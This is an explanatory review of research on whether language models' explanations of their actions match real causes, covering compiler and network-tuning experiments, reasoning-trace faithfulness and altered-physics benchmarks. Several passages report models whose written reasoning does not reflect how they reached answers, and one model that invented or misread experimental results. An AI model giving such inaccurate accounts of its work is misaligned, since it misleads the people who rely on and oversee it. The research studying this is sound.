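# Testing whether language models' explanations track real causes: tasks with known causes and controlled observations

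## What it means for an explanation to be coherent, grounded or faithful

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from very large amounts of writing, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People increasingly use them for practical jobs, such as improving software, and the models usually give reasons along with the result. These reasons tend to sound expert. A researcher can check whether they are also right by choosing a task whose causes she knows or can measure, having the model write down in advance why an action should work, and comparing those reasons with what happens.

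Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, describes one such comparison. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, had to make a short numerical program run faster. Its explanation was that the program was losing time to cache misses. A cache is a small, fast memory next to the processor, and a miss occurs when data has to come from slower memory because it is not in the cache. The model proposed reducing the misses by vectorisation, which makes the processor handle several numbers with one instruction. Over ten rounds the program got faster by at most 1.3%, but the measured miss rate stayed at about 22.2%. Chacón Sartori attributes the gain to something he did not measure, probably the prefetcher (hardware that loads data before the program asks for it) or the processor's ability to overlap instructions.

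The model works in an agent loop, where its output triggers actions. In each round, it receives measurements, writes a hypothesis about what is slowing the program, and picks a change from a fixed list. The surrounding software then makes the change, runs the program again, and sends back new measurements.

The cache-miss rate is a *proxy*, a measured signal that stands in for a cause nobody measures directly. A proxy can be misleading. For example, the miss rate can hold steady while the number of misses falls, if the program also reads memory less often. A model's *prior* is what it learned in training, as opposed to what it sees in the task. Programmers have been writing advice about caches and vectorisation for decades, and a model that has learned this advice can pick a useful edit and explain it plausibly while making almost no use of the measurements.

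An explanation is *coherent* when its steps are consistent with each other, whether or not they are true of the world. The cache explanation was coherent (misses waste time and vectorisation can reduce misses, so the code should be vectorised), and a reader can check this without running the code. An explanation is *grounded* when its causal claims match what happens in the task, as tested by observation and intervention. The cache explanation was not grounded, at least as far as the counter could show. An *effective action* is one that improves the measured outcome, whatever reason is given for it, and the edit did so.

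An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the model's answer. Nobody knows whether this one was. The model may have picked the edit because of a mistaken theory about the cache, in which case its explanation was faithful but false. Or it may have picked the edit out of something like habit, and the theory played no part in the choice. Distinguishing these possibilities requires tests on the model, not just measurements of the program.

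The table imagines four outcomes of the same task. Each lacks exactly one of the four properties.

| What happens | Coherent | Grounded | Faithful | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation contradicts itself about the current number of misses. Its prediction that misses will fall drove the choice and comes true, and the program speeds up. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model chose the edit in order to cut misses. The program speeds up, but misses do not fall. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
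| Misses fall and the program speeds up, as explained. The model would have chosen the same edit whatever the counter showed. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model chose the edit in order to cut misses, and misses fall. The edit adds other work, and the program slows down. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

"Grounded" also has an older and much broader use. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, when all their meaning seems to come from the people who read them. He compared this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more characters. He proposed tying elementary symbols to sensory representations of the things they name. A few years later, in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, he complained that the phrase was "beginning to mean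 too many things to too many people". For testing explanations, the relevant sense is whether a claim agrees with the causes in the task. A claim about cache misses, for example, should agree with how the cache misses behave. We can check this without settling whether Claude's words mean anything to Claude. Chacón Sartori likens this to the standard for a climate model, which counts as grounded because its predictions track what scientists observe. He also notes that Harnad's problem has no counterpart to the last row of the table, where a system finds the right cause and still acts badly.

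### What a reasoning trace is

Many current models write intermediate text before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. The model takes this trace as input as it continues writing, so the trace can help produce the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next piece of text, and that a written partial result gives it something to continue from. But the trace is still generated text, and nothing in the way a model works guarantees that it accurately records the computation.

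Nwadike and colleagues distinguish a faithful trace from a valid one. In a valid trace, the steps are correct under the rules of the domain and agree with each other and with the conclusion. If a model relies on an incorrect step and reports it accurately, the trace is faithful but invalid.

A correct answer does not show that the steps leading to it are valid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tests this on computer-generated school arithmetic, using small models (about the size of GPT-2, a model from 2019) trained from scratch. The program that generates the problems records which quantities depend on which, so a checker can go through a model's written steps, or trace, line by line. One problem asks for the number of organs in a salt marsh full of manatees. It sets the number of salivary glands per manatee equal to the number of manatees per marsh,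 and both are 21. A trace that adds the number of manatees where it should add the number of glands reaches the right total without an arithmetic mistake. The checker still rejects it, because that step depends on the number of glands.

On problems no harder than the training problems, correct answers and valid traces nearly always occurred together. On the hardest problems, which needed 23 operations compared with at most 15 in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only on the dependencies, so a careful reader without the map could easily have missed the error.

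Puduppully and colleagues then trained models on damaged traces. A model trained on lightly scrambled traces generated none that passed the check, yet it answered 60.1% of the hardest problems correctly, against 58.0% for the model trained on clean traces. A model trained on traces copied from unrelated problems still answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly, mostly the short ones. The models were tiny and the task was artificial, and an invalid trace does not prove that a model did no sound computation internally. Still, the conditions were about as favourable as they could be for correct answers to indicate valid traces, and they did not.

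Faithfulness is harder to establish because it depends on what happens inside the model. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the question influences the answer through the reasoning trace, and unfaithful when that influence bypasses the trace. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined nine models whose internals are open to researchers and found that the answer had often settled inside the model before the trace reached it, in which case the text written after that point did not help produce the answer.

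Some researchers think the sceptics set too strict a standard. A common test plants a hint in the question and marks the trace as unfaithful if the model follows the hint without mentioning it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses an incomplete account with an unfaithful one, since a hint can influence the answer through the trace without being explicitly mentioned. Traces also tend to be faithful when the model cannot reach the answer without them, according to earlier work that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews. It would therefore be wrong to assume that traces are generally unfaithful, though their faithfulness varies and cannot be judged from the text alone.

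### Why fluency is weak evidence

People give confident false explanations too. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually all denied that it had mattered when then asked about it directly. A false account that the speaker believes is called a *confabulation*. Neuropsychologists also use the term for the fluent but false explanations that patients with certain brain lesions give for their behaviour.

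Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by applying a theory they already hold about what causes such choices, rather than by consulting a memory of how they made it. They might say they liked a stocking for its weave, but not for its place on a table, because only the weave seems a plausible reason. The same article describes an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that tests this idea. Participants read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. They rated her, then estimated how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, estimated the same effects from a bare description. For ratings of intelligence, both groups' estimates closely matched the true effects, with correlations of 0.94 for the participants and 0.98 for the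 outsiders (1 is a perfect match). For ratings of how much they liked her, the participants' estimates had a correlation of −0.31 with the true effects, and the outsiders did about as badly.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct self-report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess could be. This is a good standard for language models too. If any textbook on program speed would list cache misses as a possible cause of a slow loop, a model's mention of cache misses provides little information about this particular loop, even when it is correct.

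Researchers disagree about how far the human result extends. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some of the passersby may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon disagreed with them about the value of verbal reports, and Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats that debate as typical of the polarised views on introspection. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article "mixed", because psychologists cite it constantly but no experimental programme has continued its work.

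Even without the psychological evidence, the way language models are trained gives reason not to trust an explanation for its fluency. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains that models develop their own strategies during training rather than being programmed directly, and that their developers cannot simply read those strategies off. Training on human writing favours text that is plausible given the text before it. Developers then often add a stage that rewards results. Puduppully and colleagues note that in prominent published recipes this reward depends on the final answer and ignores whether the reasoning trace is valid. Neither stage compares the explanation with the program at hand, although plausible explanations will often be true, since much of what people have written about compilers is true. Human readers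 are not much of a safeguard either. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) cites studies in which people misinterpreted reasoning traces and did not reliably prefer the accurate ones.

In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, the philosopher Peter Lipton (2000) distinguishes the likeliest explanation, which is the most probably true, from the loveliest, which would give the most understanding if it were true. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely but not at all lovely. Chacón Sartori describes language models as tending towards the opposite, explanations that are lovely but not especially likely.

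Lipton himself trusted loveliness more than this borrowing suggests. He held that scientists use it as a guide to what is likely, although he admitted that it is unclear why lovelier explanations should be more likely to be true. One of his examples is Ignaz Semmelweis, who wanted to know why childbed fever struck mainly in one of a hospital's two maternity wards. Medical students examined women in that ward straight after performing autopsies, and Semmelweis inferred that they carried the infection. This explanation was lovely, but he also tested it by having the students disinfect their hands, after which the women in that ward stopped catching the fever.

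### Three requirements for a test

According to Chacón Sartori, if a task is to catch coherent but wrong explanations, the gap between the signals the model sees and the causes that decide the outcome must be known and measurable. Otherwise, a wrong explanation could mean either that the model reasoned badly from good evidence or that the evidence never contained the answer. In the cache case, the model was given a few hardware counters but no information about the prefetcher, so part of its error may be due to the limited evidence.

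The model must also explicitly record its reasoning and state a hypothesis before the result comes in, so that the explanation can't be reinterpreted afterwards to fit the result. A loose remark about "memory behaviour" can pass as a success whatever the counters show, so the hypothesis needs to be a prediction that can fail, such as "this edit will lower the cache-miss rate". Chacón Sartori had the model fill in a fixed format and considered this enough to guarantee coherence, so he did not measure it. That seems too generous, since the fields of a completed form can still contradict each other.

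Finally, something other than the model's own account must verify the causal claim, so that a person or a second language model does not accept it just because it is plausible. If an explanation predicts that the miss rate will fall and the rate does not change, that is fairly strong evidence against the explanation. A fall in the rate is weaker evidence in favour, because it may have happened for an unrelated reason. Chacón Sartori acknowledges this, and also that a correct mechanism may be too fine for the counters to register. A stronger check is to change only the suspected cause and observe the outcome, as Semmelweis did when he had students wash their hands.

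## Choosing tasks whose causes are known

A test can catch a wrong explanation only if its designer knows the right one. The designer can know it in four main ways, some much more reliable than others.

The safest way to know a task's causes is to write them into a program. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) simulates an importer's supply chain, where a single random seed (the number that starts a computer's sequence of random draws) fixes every port blockage and supplier failure before the model makes its first decision. The researchers can replay the seed and look up what went wrong in any week. A bug in the program could still make the recorded cause differ from the one that raised costs. Even a correct record applies only to the simulated company, where problems with ports, suppliers and customers occur independently, whereas in a real supply chain they may be linked.

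The next safest approach is to choose the causes and let a simulator compute their effects from physical law. In one task from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), the model has to identify the ions in a chemical sample, and a simulator uses thermodynamic data to compute how the sample behaves. The designers know which ions are present, but the simulated reactions are only as accurate as the data and approximations behind them. Where these depart from real chemistry, a model that reasons correctly about the real reactions could lose marks. Simulators also use approximations to keep the arithmetic stable. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) simulates particles that move under invented forces and softens those forces slightly, so at very short distances the particles do not quite follow the law that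 the designers wrote down.

A designer can also build the causes into a physical object. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) uses a puzzle box with four moving parts that block one another in a fixed pattern. The builder knows the pattern, and the test doesn't need a simulator with accurate physics. But a robot arm moves the parts, so a poor grip or a sensor error can make a movable part seem stuck.

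The weakest option is to infer causes from instruments, as Chacón Sartori did with hardware counters. The designer then does not know the cause either, and the prefetcher was only Chacón Sartori's best guess. He points out that the choice of counters partly determines which explanations can pass, since a correct explanation will look wrong if it involves something no counter measures.

Ranking the tasks by realism would roughly reverse this order. Real processors matter to computer owners, while an imaginary importer's stock shortage has no practical importance. One way around this trade-off is to study a real system alongside a simulated copy, as Zenkri and Brock do with their box.

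### The observability gap

Even if the task's designer knows the causes, the signals the model receives may not be enough to identify them. Chacón Sartori proposes measuring this with the *observability gap*, the share of the uncertainty about the causes that the signals leave unresolved.

Let C be the cause and O the observation. The uncertainty about C before any observation is its *entropy*:

H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

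Here p(c) is the probability of each possible cause, and the sum runs over all of them. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Two equally likely causes give 1 bit, four give 2 bits, and a cause that is certain gives 0. An observation changes the probabilities, and the same formula then gives the remaining uncertainty. H(C|O) is the average remaining uncertainty over all possible observations, weighted by how often each occurs.

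*Mutual information* is the amount by which the observation reduces the uncertainty on average, so I(O;C) = H(C) − H(C|O). Dividing it by H(C) gives the share of the uncertainty that the signals remove, and subtracting that from 1 gives the share that remains:

Gap = 1 − I(O;C)/H(C) = H(C|O)/H(C)

The gap is 0 if the signals always identify the cause and 1 if they reveal nothing about it.

Suppose a program is slow for one of four equally likely reasons, two involving memory and two involving calculation. The only signal shows whether the processor is waiting for memory. The entropy of the cause is 2 bits before the signal and 1 bit after it, because two equally likely causes remain. The signal therefore supplies 1 of the 2 bits, and the gap is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

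Suppose there are two equally likely causes, and an instrument indicates which one is present but is wrong 10% of the time. The entropy starts at 1 bit. After either reading, one cause has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits. The gap is therefore about 0.47, which means nearly half of the original uncertainty remains.

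Taking more readings narrows the gap in the second case, to about 0.14 with three readings whose errors are independent. More readings don't help in the first case, because the signal never distinguishes the two causes within a pair. When the model runs its own experiments, the designer should therefore calculate the gap for the best evidence the model could have collected, since failing to collect it may be the model's own mistake.

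### What the gap leaves out

The two examples have nearly the same gap, but the second is easier. A perfect reasoner would name the right cause half the time in the first and 90% of the time in the second. A designer can't infer this score from the gap, so she should work it out separately.

The formula also requires a probability for every cause. If the first of the two causes in the second example is a fault that is present only 5% of the time, the same instrument has a gap of about 0.60 instead of 0.47. The designer of a seeded program can calculate these probabilities or estimate them by running the program many times. Nobody has a list of everything that could slow down a loop on real hardware, or knows how likely each item is. If a cause varies continuously, as the strength of a force does, the designer also has to divide it into steps, and the gap depends on the size of those steps.

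Chacón Sartori requires the gap to be known and measurable, but he reports no estimate of it for his own two tasks. He describes one as low in observability because hardware counters are indirect, and the other as high because training measurements are direct. This judgement is reasonable, but without a measurement the tasks do not meet his stated requirement.

The formula also counts all information equally, whether or not it matters to the decision. If a machine has ten switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and nine are visible, the gap is only 0.1. But if the hidden switch alone determines whether the machine is safe to start, the signals are useless for that decision. Conversely, if both memory problems in the first example had the same remedy, a gap of 0.5 would not affect the choice of remedy, though it would still prevent a full explanation.

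Finally, the gap describes what an ideal observer could learn from the signals, but a real observer may not know how to read them. If a gauge always reads ten degrees too low, each reading still corresponds to one true temperature, so the gap is zero. Someone who takes the gauge at face value will still be wrong every time. Deb and Krishnan build this kind of bias into their simulation, where a supplier's scorecard looks one grade better than the supplier is.

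The gap is most informative when it is close to zero and the observer has what it needs to read the signals, because a wrong explanation is then not due to inadequate evidence. When the gap is large, a good explanation should present several causes as possible, and one that confidently names a single cause is poor even if the guess turns out to be right.

### A checklist for designers

A designer can check most of what matters without calculating an exact gap. A good task meets six conditions:

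1. The designer knows the causes, preferably because her own program generated them. She should still change one cause at a time and confirm that the outcome changes as it should, which will catch many bugs.
2. She can adjust the signals while the causes stay the same, for example by adding noise or hiding a measurement. It also helps to control what the model knows beforehand. Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *PhysGym*, vary how much prior knowledge the model receives about a physics problem.
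3. The outcome needs no human judgement. A running time or the distance between a predicted and an actual position will do.
4. Rival causes predict different observations, at least in some experiment that the model can run. If they never do, no amount of good reasoning can choose between them.
5. She can produce fresh instances that no model has memorised. A new random seed is the cheapest way. Wiemann and colleagues instead keep 11 of their 22 simulated worlds private.
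6. There is a chance baseline, meaning the score that a model would get without using the evidence. If cache misses are the true cause in 70% of the programs, a model that always blames cache misses will score 70%.

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a collision experiment that illustrates the fourth condition. In one simulated scene, a red ball and a blue ball change colour when they collide, and change back when they collide again. The balls might be exchanging colours, or each might be flipping to the other colour by itself, and both explanations fit these observations. The model GPT-6-Astra then made two red balls collide, which should leave both red if they exchange colours and turn both blue if they flip. Both stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

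### Worlds with altered physical laws

Physics is a good subject for such tasks because models have learned a lot of it, and a designer can change its laws within a task so that the textbook explanation is wrong.

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) contains 108 altered laws, made from 12 real ones by changing a mathematical operation or a number such as an exponent. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. An easy variant changes the exponent of r from 2 to 1.5. A medium variant also squares the product of the masses, and a hard one replaces that product with a sum, which gives F = G′(m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5. The constant's units change so that the two sides of the equation still match.

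Each law appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the simplest, the model chooses the masses and the distance and receives the force. In the other two, the law is one step in a longer calculation. In one task about the speed of sound, the model sets the distance to a wall and the temperature and other properties of a gas, but receives only the time an echo takes to return. It is given the relation between echo time and speed, and has to work back to the law for the speed. It gets ten rounds of up to 20 experiments each and then submits a formula.

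Zheng and colleagues score the formula in two ways. The first score, symbolic accuracy, measures whether the formula has the same form as the hidden law. The values of constants do not matter, but exponents must match, so an exponent of 2.02 instead of 2 is wrong. Another language model judges this, and it agreed with human experts on 98.3% of 120 test pairs. The second score is the formula's prediction error on 5,000 new inputs, which needs no judge.

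GPT-5, the best of the 11 models tested, found the right form in 72.9% of cases overall. It scored 92.4% on easy laws in the simplest setting and 29.9% on hard laws in the most complex one. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for three newer but lighter models. With a basic agent loop, these scored between 37.7% and 66.5% overall, and none scored above 12.5% on the hardest tasks.

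The chance baseline is unusually clear because every model scored zero when Zheng and colleagues asked for the law without letting the models run any experiments. On an older set of problems, which rearranges real equations without altering them, GPT-4.1 got 35.1% right from memory under the same conditions. Later models may score higher on the altered laws because the paper prints all of them, so they may have appeared in training data.

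Zheng and colleagues also prove that, without noise, a finite number of experiments is enough to identify each law, so a model could bring the observability gap to zero. But the proof assumes that some set of experiments distinguishes all the candidate laws, which is most of what we would want it to show. It also does not establish that the 200 experiments allowed are enough.

One failed run shows why altered laws are useful for testing explanations. Gemini 2.5 Flash was studying heat transfer, where the textbook law is Q = mcΔT (mass times specific heat times change in temperature). Its experiments showed that this law did not fit, and the few simple variations it tried, such as squaring one of the terms, did not fit either. It submitted the textbook law anyway, on the grounds that it was the most widely recognised. In this run the model could write and run code. Without that tool, the same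 model found that the heat depended on c^2.5.

NewtonBench has limits as a test of explanations. Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-AutoSciLab* that the benchmark gives the model the relevant variables, and identifying them is often the hard part of explaining something. Requiring the exact form of a formula is also a demanding standard when the data are imperfect. Noise at a level of only 0.0001 cut GPT-5-mini's symbolic accuracy by 13–15%. As the noise rose further, its accuracy kept falling but its prediction error stayed fairly stable. In *Model Discovery Agent*, Murphy (2026) instead scores only the model's forecasts of the results of experiments it has not seen. This removes the need for a judge, but a good forecast can come from a wrong account of the causes.

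Wiemann and colleagues score both predictions and explanations. Their 22 worlds have stranger physics than NewtonBench's, including invisible particles that pull on the visible ones and forces that change over time. The model places test particles, receives slightly noisy measurements of how they move, and submits a program that predicts the motion and an explanation in words. It passes if the prediction error is below 10% and the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1. A language model grades the explanation using a guide written by people. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26.4% of worlds with one attempt and half of them with five. Some failures occurred because the model didn't collect evidence it could have collected. In one case, it missed that a force changed over time because it had measured the particles at too few moments.

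Predictions could improve without explanations improving. GPT-5.5's predictions kept getting better with more rounds of experiments, but its explanations stopped improving after the fourth round. Yu and colleagues saw this more clearly when they gave Gemini 3.7 Flash software that keeps track of its hypotheses and the evidence for each. Its prediction error on these worlds fell from 0.121 to 0.012, but the judge's score for its explanations did not improve, going from 0.539 to 0.506.

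Wiemann and colleagues also included a baseline in which the computer places the test particles at random. The two strongest models did better when they designed their own experiments. The open-source models did about as well either way, which suggests that they were not choosing experiments to test their ideas.

Yu and colleagues studied the errors of a lighter model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on NewtonBench. In 25.1% of 243 runs, it produced claims that its own data did not support, for instance by misreading or inventing a result. In another 15.7%, it identified a conflict between the evidence and its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. The extra software reduced these figures to 19.8% and 9.5%.

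The worlds of Yang and colleagues are harder still, because the model is told only to explore freely, not that there is anything to discover. It can push, throw and hold objects in a simulated room, and build simple instruments. Fourteen scenes each have one altered physical law, and a fifteenth has ordinary physics. A language model judges separately whether the final report states the law correctly and whether the recorded experiments support everything in it. GPT-6-Astra passed both tests in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. The experiments supported 97.6% of GPT-6-Astra's reports, but only 19.0% of its reports stated the complete law. Claude Opus 5 stated the law correctly nearly as often, at 16.7%, but none of its reports passed the evidence test. The standard is strict, since a single unsupported claim fails the whole report. The judge, GPT-6.1-Sol, comes from the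 same company as the only model that succeeded.

The ordinary scene was a useful control. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on it, either for claiming altered laws that did not exist or for explaining ordinary events without enough support. One model, DeepSeek-Flash, noticed that a ball travelled further on a grey tile after equal pushes and concluded that the tile, which was only decoration, had less friction. The ball had already been moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could explain the result, and the model had not tested this by starting the ball from rest.

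## The compiler and neural-network tuning experiments

The cache-miss explanation came from one of two experiments that Chacón Sartori ran between late December 2025 and late January 2026. In the first, the model tried to make numerical programs faster by giving hints to the compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor. In the second, it tried to improve a small neural network by adjusting its training settings. He chose these tasks because a program's running time and a network's error can be measured without anyone having to judge the outcome. He also wanted one task with very indirect evidence, from processor counters, and one with very direct evidence, from measurements of training.

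Both experiments use the same agent loop, which Chacón Sartori calls the Metric-Reasoning Loop. In each round, the model sees the latest measurements and a record of some earlier rounds, writes a hypothesis, and picks a change from a fixed list. It then receives new measurements. The model has to set out its reasoning in explicit steps and answer in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information, so the hypothesis and the change can be scored separately. The main model was Claude Opus 4.5. Chacón Sartori set its temperature to 0 so that it always chose the most likely continuation, and he ran the jobs one at a time so that they would not slow one another down. He used GPT-5.2 with the same instructions as a check, but gives no separate headline figures for it.

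### The two tasks

The compiler task used ten programs from Ohio State University's *PolyBench/C 4.2* (2016), a collection of 30 numerical computations. Three (gemm, 2mm and 3mm) multiply matrices, four (atax, bicg, gemver and mvt) combine matrices with vectors, and three (jacobi-2d, seidel-2d and heat-3d) repeatedly update every cell of a grid from its neighbours. Chacón Sartori compiled them with Clang 15 at its -O2 setting, which already applies many optimisations, so the model was searching for further speedups.

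The model received three figures from the processor's counters: the number of instructions completed per clock cycle, the miss rate of the L1 data cache (the smallest and fastest cache), and the share of branches that the processor predicted wrongly. A processor predicts which way an "if" will go, and loses time when the prediction is wrong. The model could choose among 12 hints, which covered vectorisation, unrolling, interleaving and prefetching. Unrolling copies the body of a loop several times so that the program spends less time on counting, interleaving overlaps several passes through a loop, and prefetching requests data before the program needs it. Each program went through ten rounds, with 20 repetitions of every configuration.

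In the tuning task, the language model adjusted *hyperparameters*, the settings a person normally chooses before training a network. The network was a convolutional network, which detects patterns in patches of an image. It had about 530,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned to sort small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten categories such as cats and trucks.

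After each training run, the model received the network's loss, a measure of its errors, on the training images and on separate validation images. It also received the accuracy on the validation images, the average and maximum size of the gradient (the quantity from which training computes each change to the parameters), how much the loss varied between batches of images, and how fast it was improving. The 24 possible moves covered the learning rate (which scales each change to the parameters), the batch size, the optimiser (the rule for computing the changes), measures against memorising the training images, and limits on the gradient. The experiment again had ten rounds, each with ten passes through the training images. Accuracy started at 78.6%, and the best configuration reached 82.4%.

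### Scoring a round

The *action success rate* (ActSR) is the share of rounds in which the model's change improved the outcome, whatever reason the model gave for it. The *abductive success rate* (ASR) is the share of rounds in which the model's hypothesis matched the changes in the measurements. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to an explanation of it.

In the compiler task, a round could succeed on the first score, for the action, and fail on the second, for the hypothesis. In the cache-miss case, this would happen if a vectorisation hint made the program faster but left the miss rate unchanged. The program, jacobi-2d, repeatedly replaces each cell of a grid with the average of itself and its four neighbours. Over ten rounds, the best version ran 1.0127 times as fast as the original, and the miss rate stayed between 22.17% and 22.18%.

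In the third round of the tuning task, by contrast, the model's hypothesis succeeded but its action failed. The model had switched the optimiser to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simple rule that moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. The gradient had then spiked, and the loss had become more variable. The model concluded that the switch had made training unstable, which was consistent with the measurements. To fix this, it turned on gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a limit (here 1.0), but the validation loss worsened from 0.77 to 1.17.

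Chacón Sartori reports the first three rows of the table below. He does not report how often the action and the hypothesis succeeded in the same round, but their separate success rates limit how often this could have happened. In the compiler task, for example, the rates of 72% and 41% add up to 113%, so both must have succeeded in at least 13% of rounds.

| | Compiler hints | Network tuning |
|---|---|---|
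| Action succeeded (ActSR) | 72% | 60% |
| Hypothesis succeeded (ASR) | 41% | 90% |
| Gap (ActSR − ASR) | +31 points | −30 points |
| Both succeeded | 13–41% | 50–60% |
| Only the action succeeded | 31–59% | 0–10% |
| Only the hypothesis succeeded | 0–28% | 30–40% |

He calls this reversal the Bidirectional Coherence Paradox. The gap differs by 61 points between the tasks (95% confidence interval 33.1 to 91.3). His description of the tuning result as "grounded without success" fits at most 40% of the tuning rounds. In at least half of the rounds, the model had a correct hypothesis and made a change that helped.

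### The Epistemic Triangle

To explain the reversal, Chacón Sartori proposes the Epistemic Triangle, whose corners are the signals the language model observes, its priors from training, and its knowledge of the domain. The priors are rules of thumb, such as unrolling nested loops with short bodies. Domain knowledge is more general, such as how a compiler works, and lets the model connect a rule of thumb with an observation in a coherent account.

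When the signals contain little information, the model's output depends mostly on its priors, such as rules of thumb about compilers. Many of these rules are sound, so the model's changes often work. But its explanation comes from the same rules, and the signals give it no basis for correcting that explanation when a rule does not apply to the program. With informative signals, the model reaches the right diagnosis but still has to choose a remedy. Its rules of thumb are less reliable for tuning networks, where the settings interact and there are more possible changes.

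He offers this as a candidate explanation and derives three predictions from it:

- Tasks with intermediate observability, such as speeding up database queries, should have gaps between +31 and −30 points.
- Among tasks with poor signals, those for which the model has weaker priors should have smaller positive gaps.
- Among tasks with good signals, those with simpler sets of moves should have smaller negative gaps.

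The first prediction is hard to disprove, because many results would lie between +31 and −30. The other two are more precise, but they concern the strength of priors and the set of moves. He also lists both of these as rival explanations of his result, so confirming the predictions would not show that observability matters.

### Differences between the tasks

These rival explanations are possible because Chacón Sartori compared two tasks that differ in more than observability, and did not vary observability within either task. One task has 12 moves and the other has 24. Advice on optimising loops has been fairly consistent for decades, while advice on training networks is mixed and changes quickly. It is also easier to predict what a hint will do to a simple loop than what a new learning rate will do to a network.

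His main reply is that these differences would not reverse the gap. If tuning were harder, or if a longer list of moves made every decision worse, both rates should be lower for tuning, but ASR was much higher. This reply holds if difficulty is a single scale, but a task can be easy to diagnose and hard to fix, and then the gap would reverse. Of the 61 points, 49 come from the difference in ASR and 12 from the difference in ActSR. Better signals may well explain the 49, but the 12 could easily come from the longer list of moves or from interactions between settings.

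He concedes much of this. He calls the design quasi-experimental and claims only that observability varies with the direction of the gap. As a next step, he suggests degrading the signals in the tuning task while keeping everything else the same. Other researchers have run this kind of experiment on other tasks.

### What the hypothesis score credits

Most of the swing comes from ASR, but the two cases suggest that ASR may not measure the same thing in both tasks. In the jacobi-2d case, the model predicted that vectorisation would reduce cache misses. In the SGD case, it diagnosed a problem already visible in the measurements, and the hypothesis earned credit because the gradient had spiked. Describing a spike after seeing it is much easier than predicting the effect of an edit. If the model had received credit in the compiler task for pointing out that the miss rate was about 22%, its ASR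 there would have been higher too.

Chacón Sartori's general definition fits forecasts better than diagnoses. In his example, a model claims that a lower learning rate will stabilise training and gets credit if the stability measurements improve. By that standard, the clipping round would need a prediction about what clipping would do, and he reports none. It would help to sort all the tuning hypotheses into forecasts and diagnoses and report a separate ASR for each group.

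Even a forecast can get credit by luck, when a measurement changes as predicted for an unrelated reason. This is more likely in the tuning task, which has more measurements. These measurements also tend to move together, because a network that trains better usually has lower loss, higher accuracy and faster improvement. The opposite error, rejecting a correct hypothesis, is more likely in the compiler task, which has only three counters.

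Chacón Sartori acknowledges both kinds of error and estimates that they make his ASR values uncertain by 10 to 15 points. Errors of that size would not remove the reversal. If the compiler ASR were 56% and the tuning ASR 75%, the gaps would still be +16 and −15. But he doesn't explain how he made the estimate, and it would not account for a difference in what the score measures. He also argues that when a system's workings are hidden, correct predictions about measurements are the only grounding anyone can assess. This is a reasonable defence of using measurements, but it doesn't justify accepting such loose predictions.

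A stricter rule is practical. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a research agent for aerospace control problems that must write down, before each run, the mechanism it expects and a numerical result that would count as failure. Under a similar rule in the compiler task, the model might have to predict that the miss rate will fall below 21%, so a drop from 22.18% to 22.17% would get no credit.

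Chacón Sartori concluded that letting the models reason for longer increased their self-consistency, which casts doubt on his assumption that the required format kept coherence constant. He could have scored the JSON answers for contradictions fairly easily. Without such scores, we don't know how many of the failed hypotheses were coherent.

### Whether the speedup is real

The best jacobi-2d speedup, 1.27%, is so small that it may be noise. Ohio State University's *PolyBench/C* (2012), an earlier version of the collection, includes a timing script that runs a program five times, drops the two extreme times, and checks that the remaining three deviate by no more than 5%. A 1.27% speedup is well within that tolerance. However, public timings of the 3mm program on *PolyBench-C*, a page of user-uploaded results, have an average standard deviation of only 0.8%.

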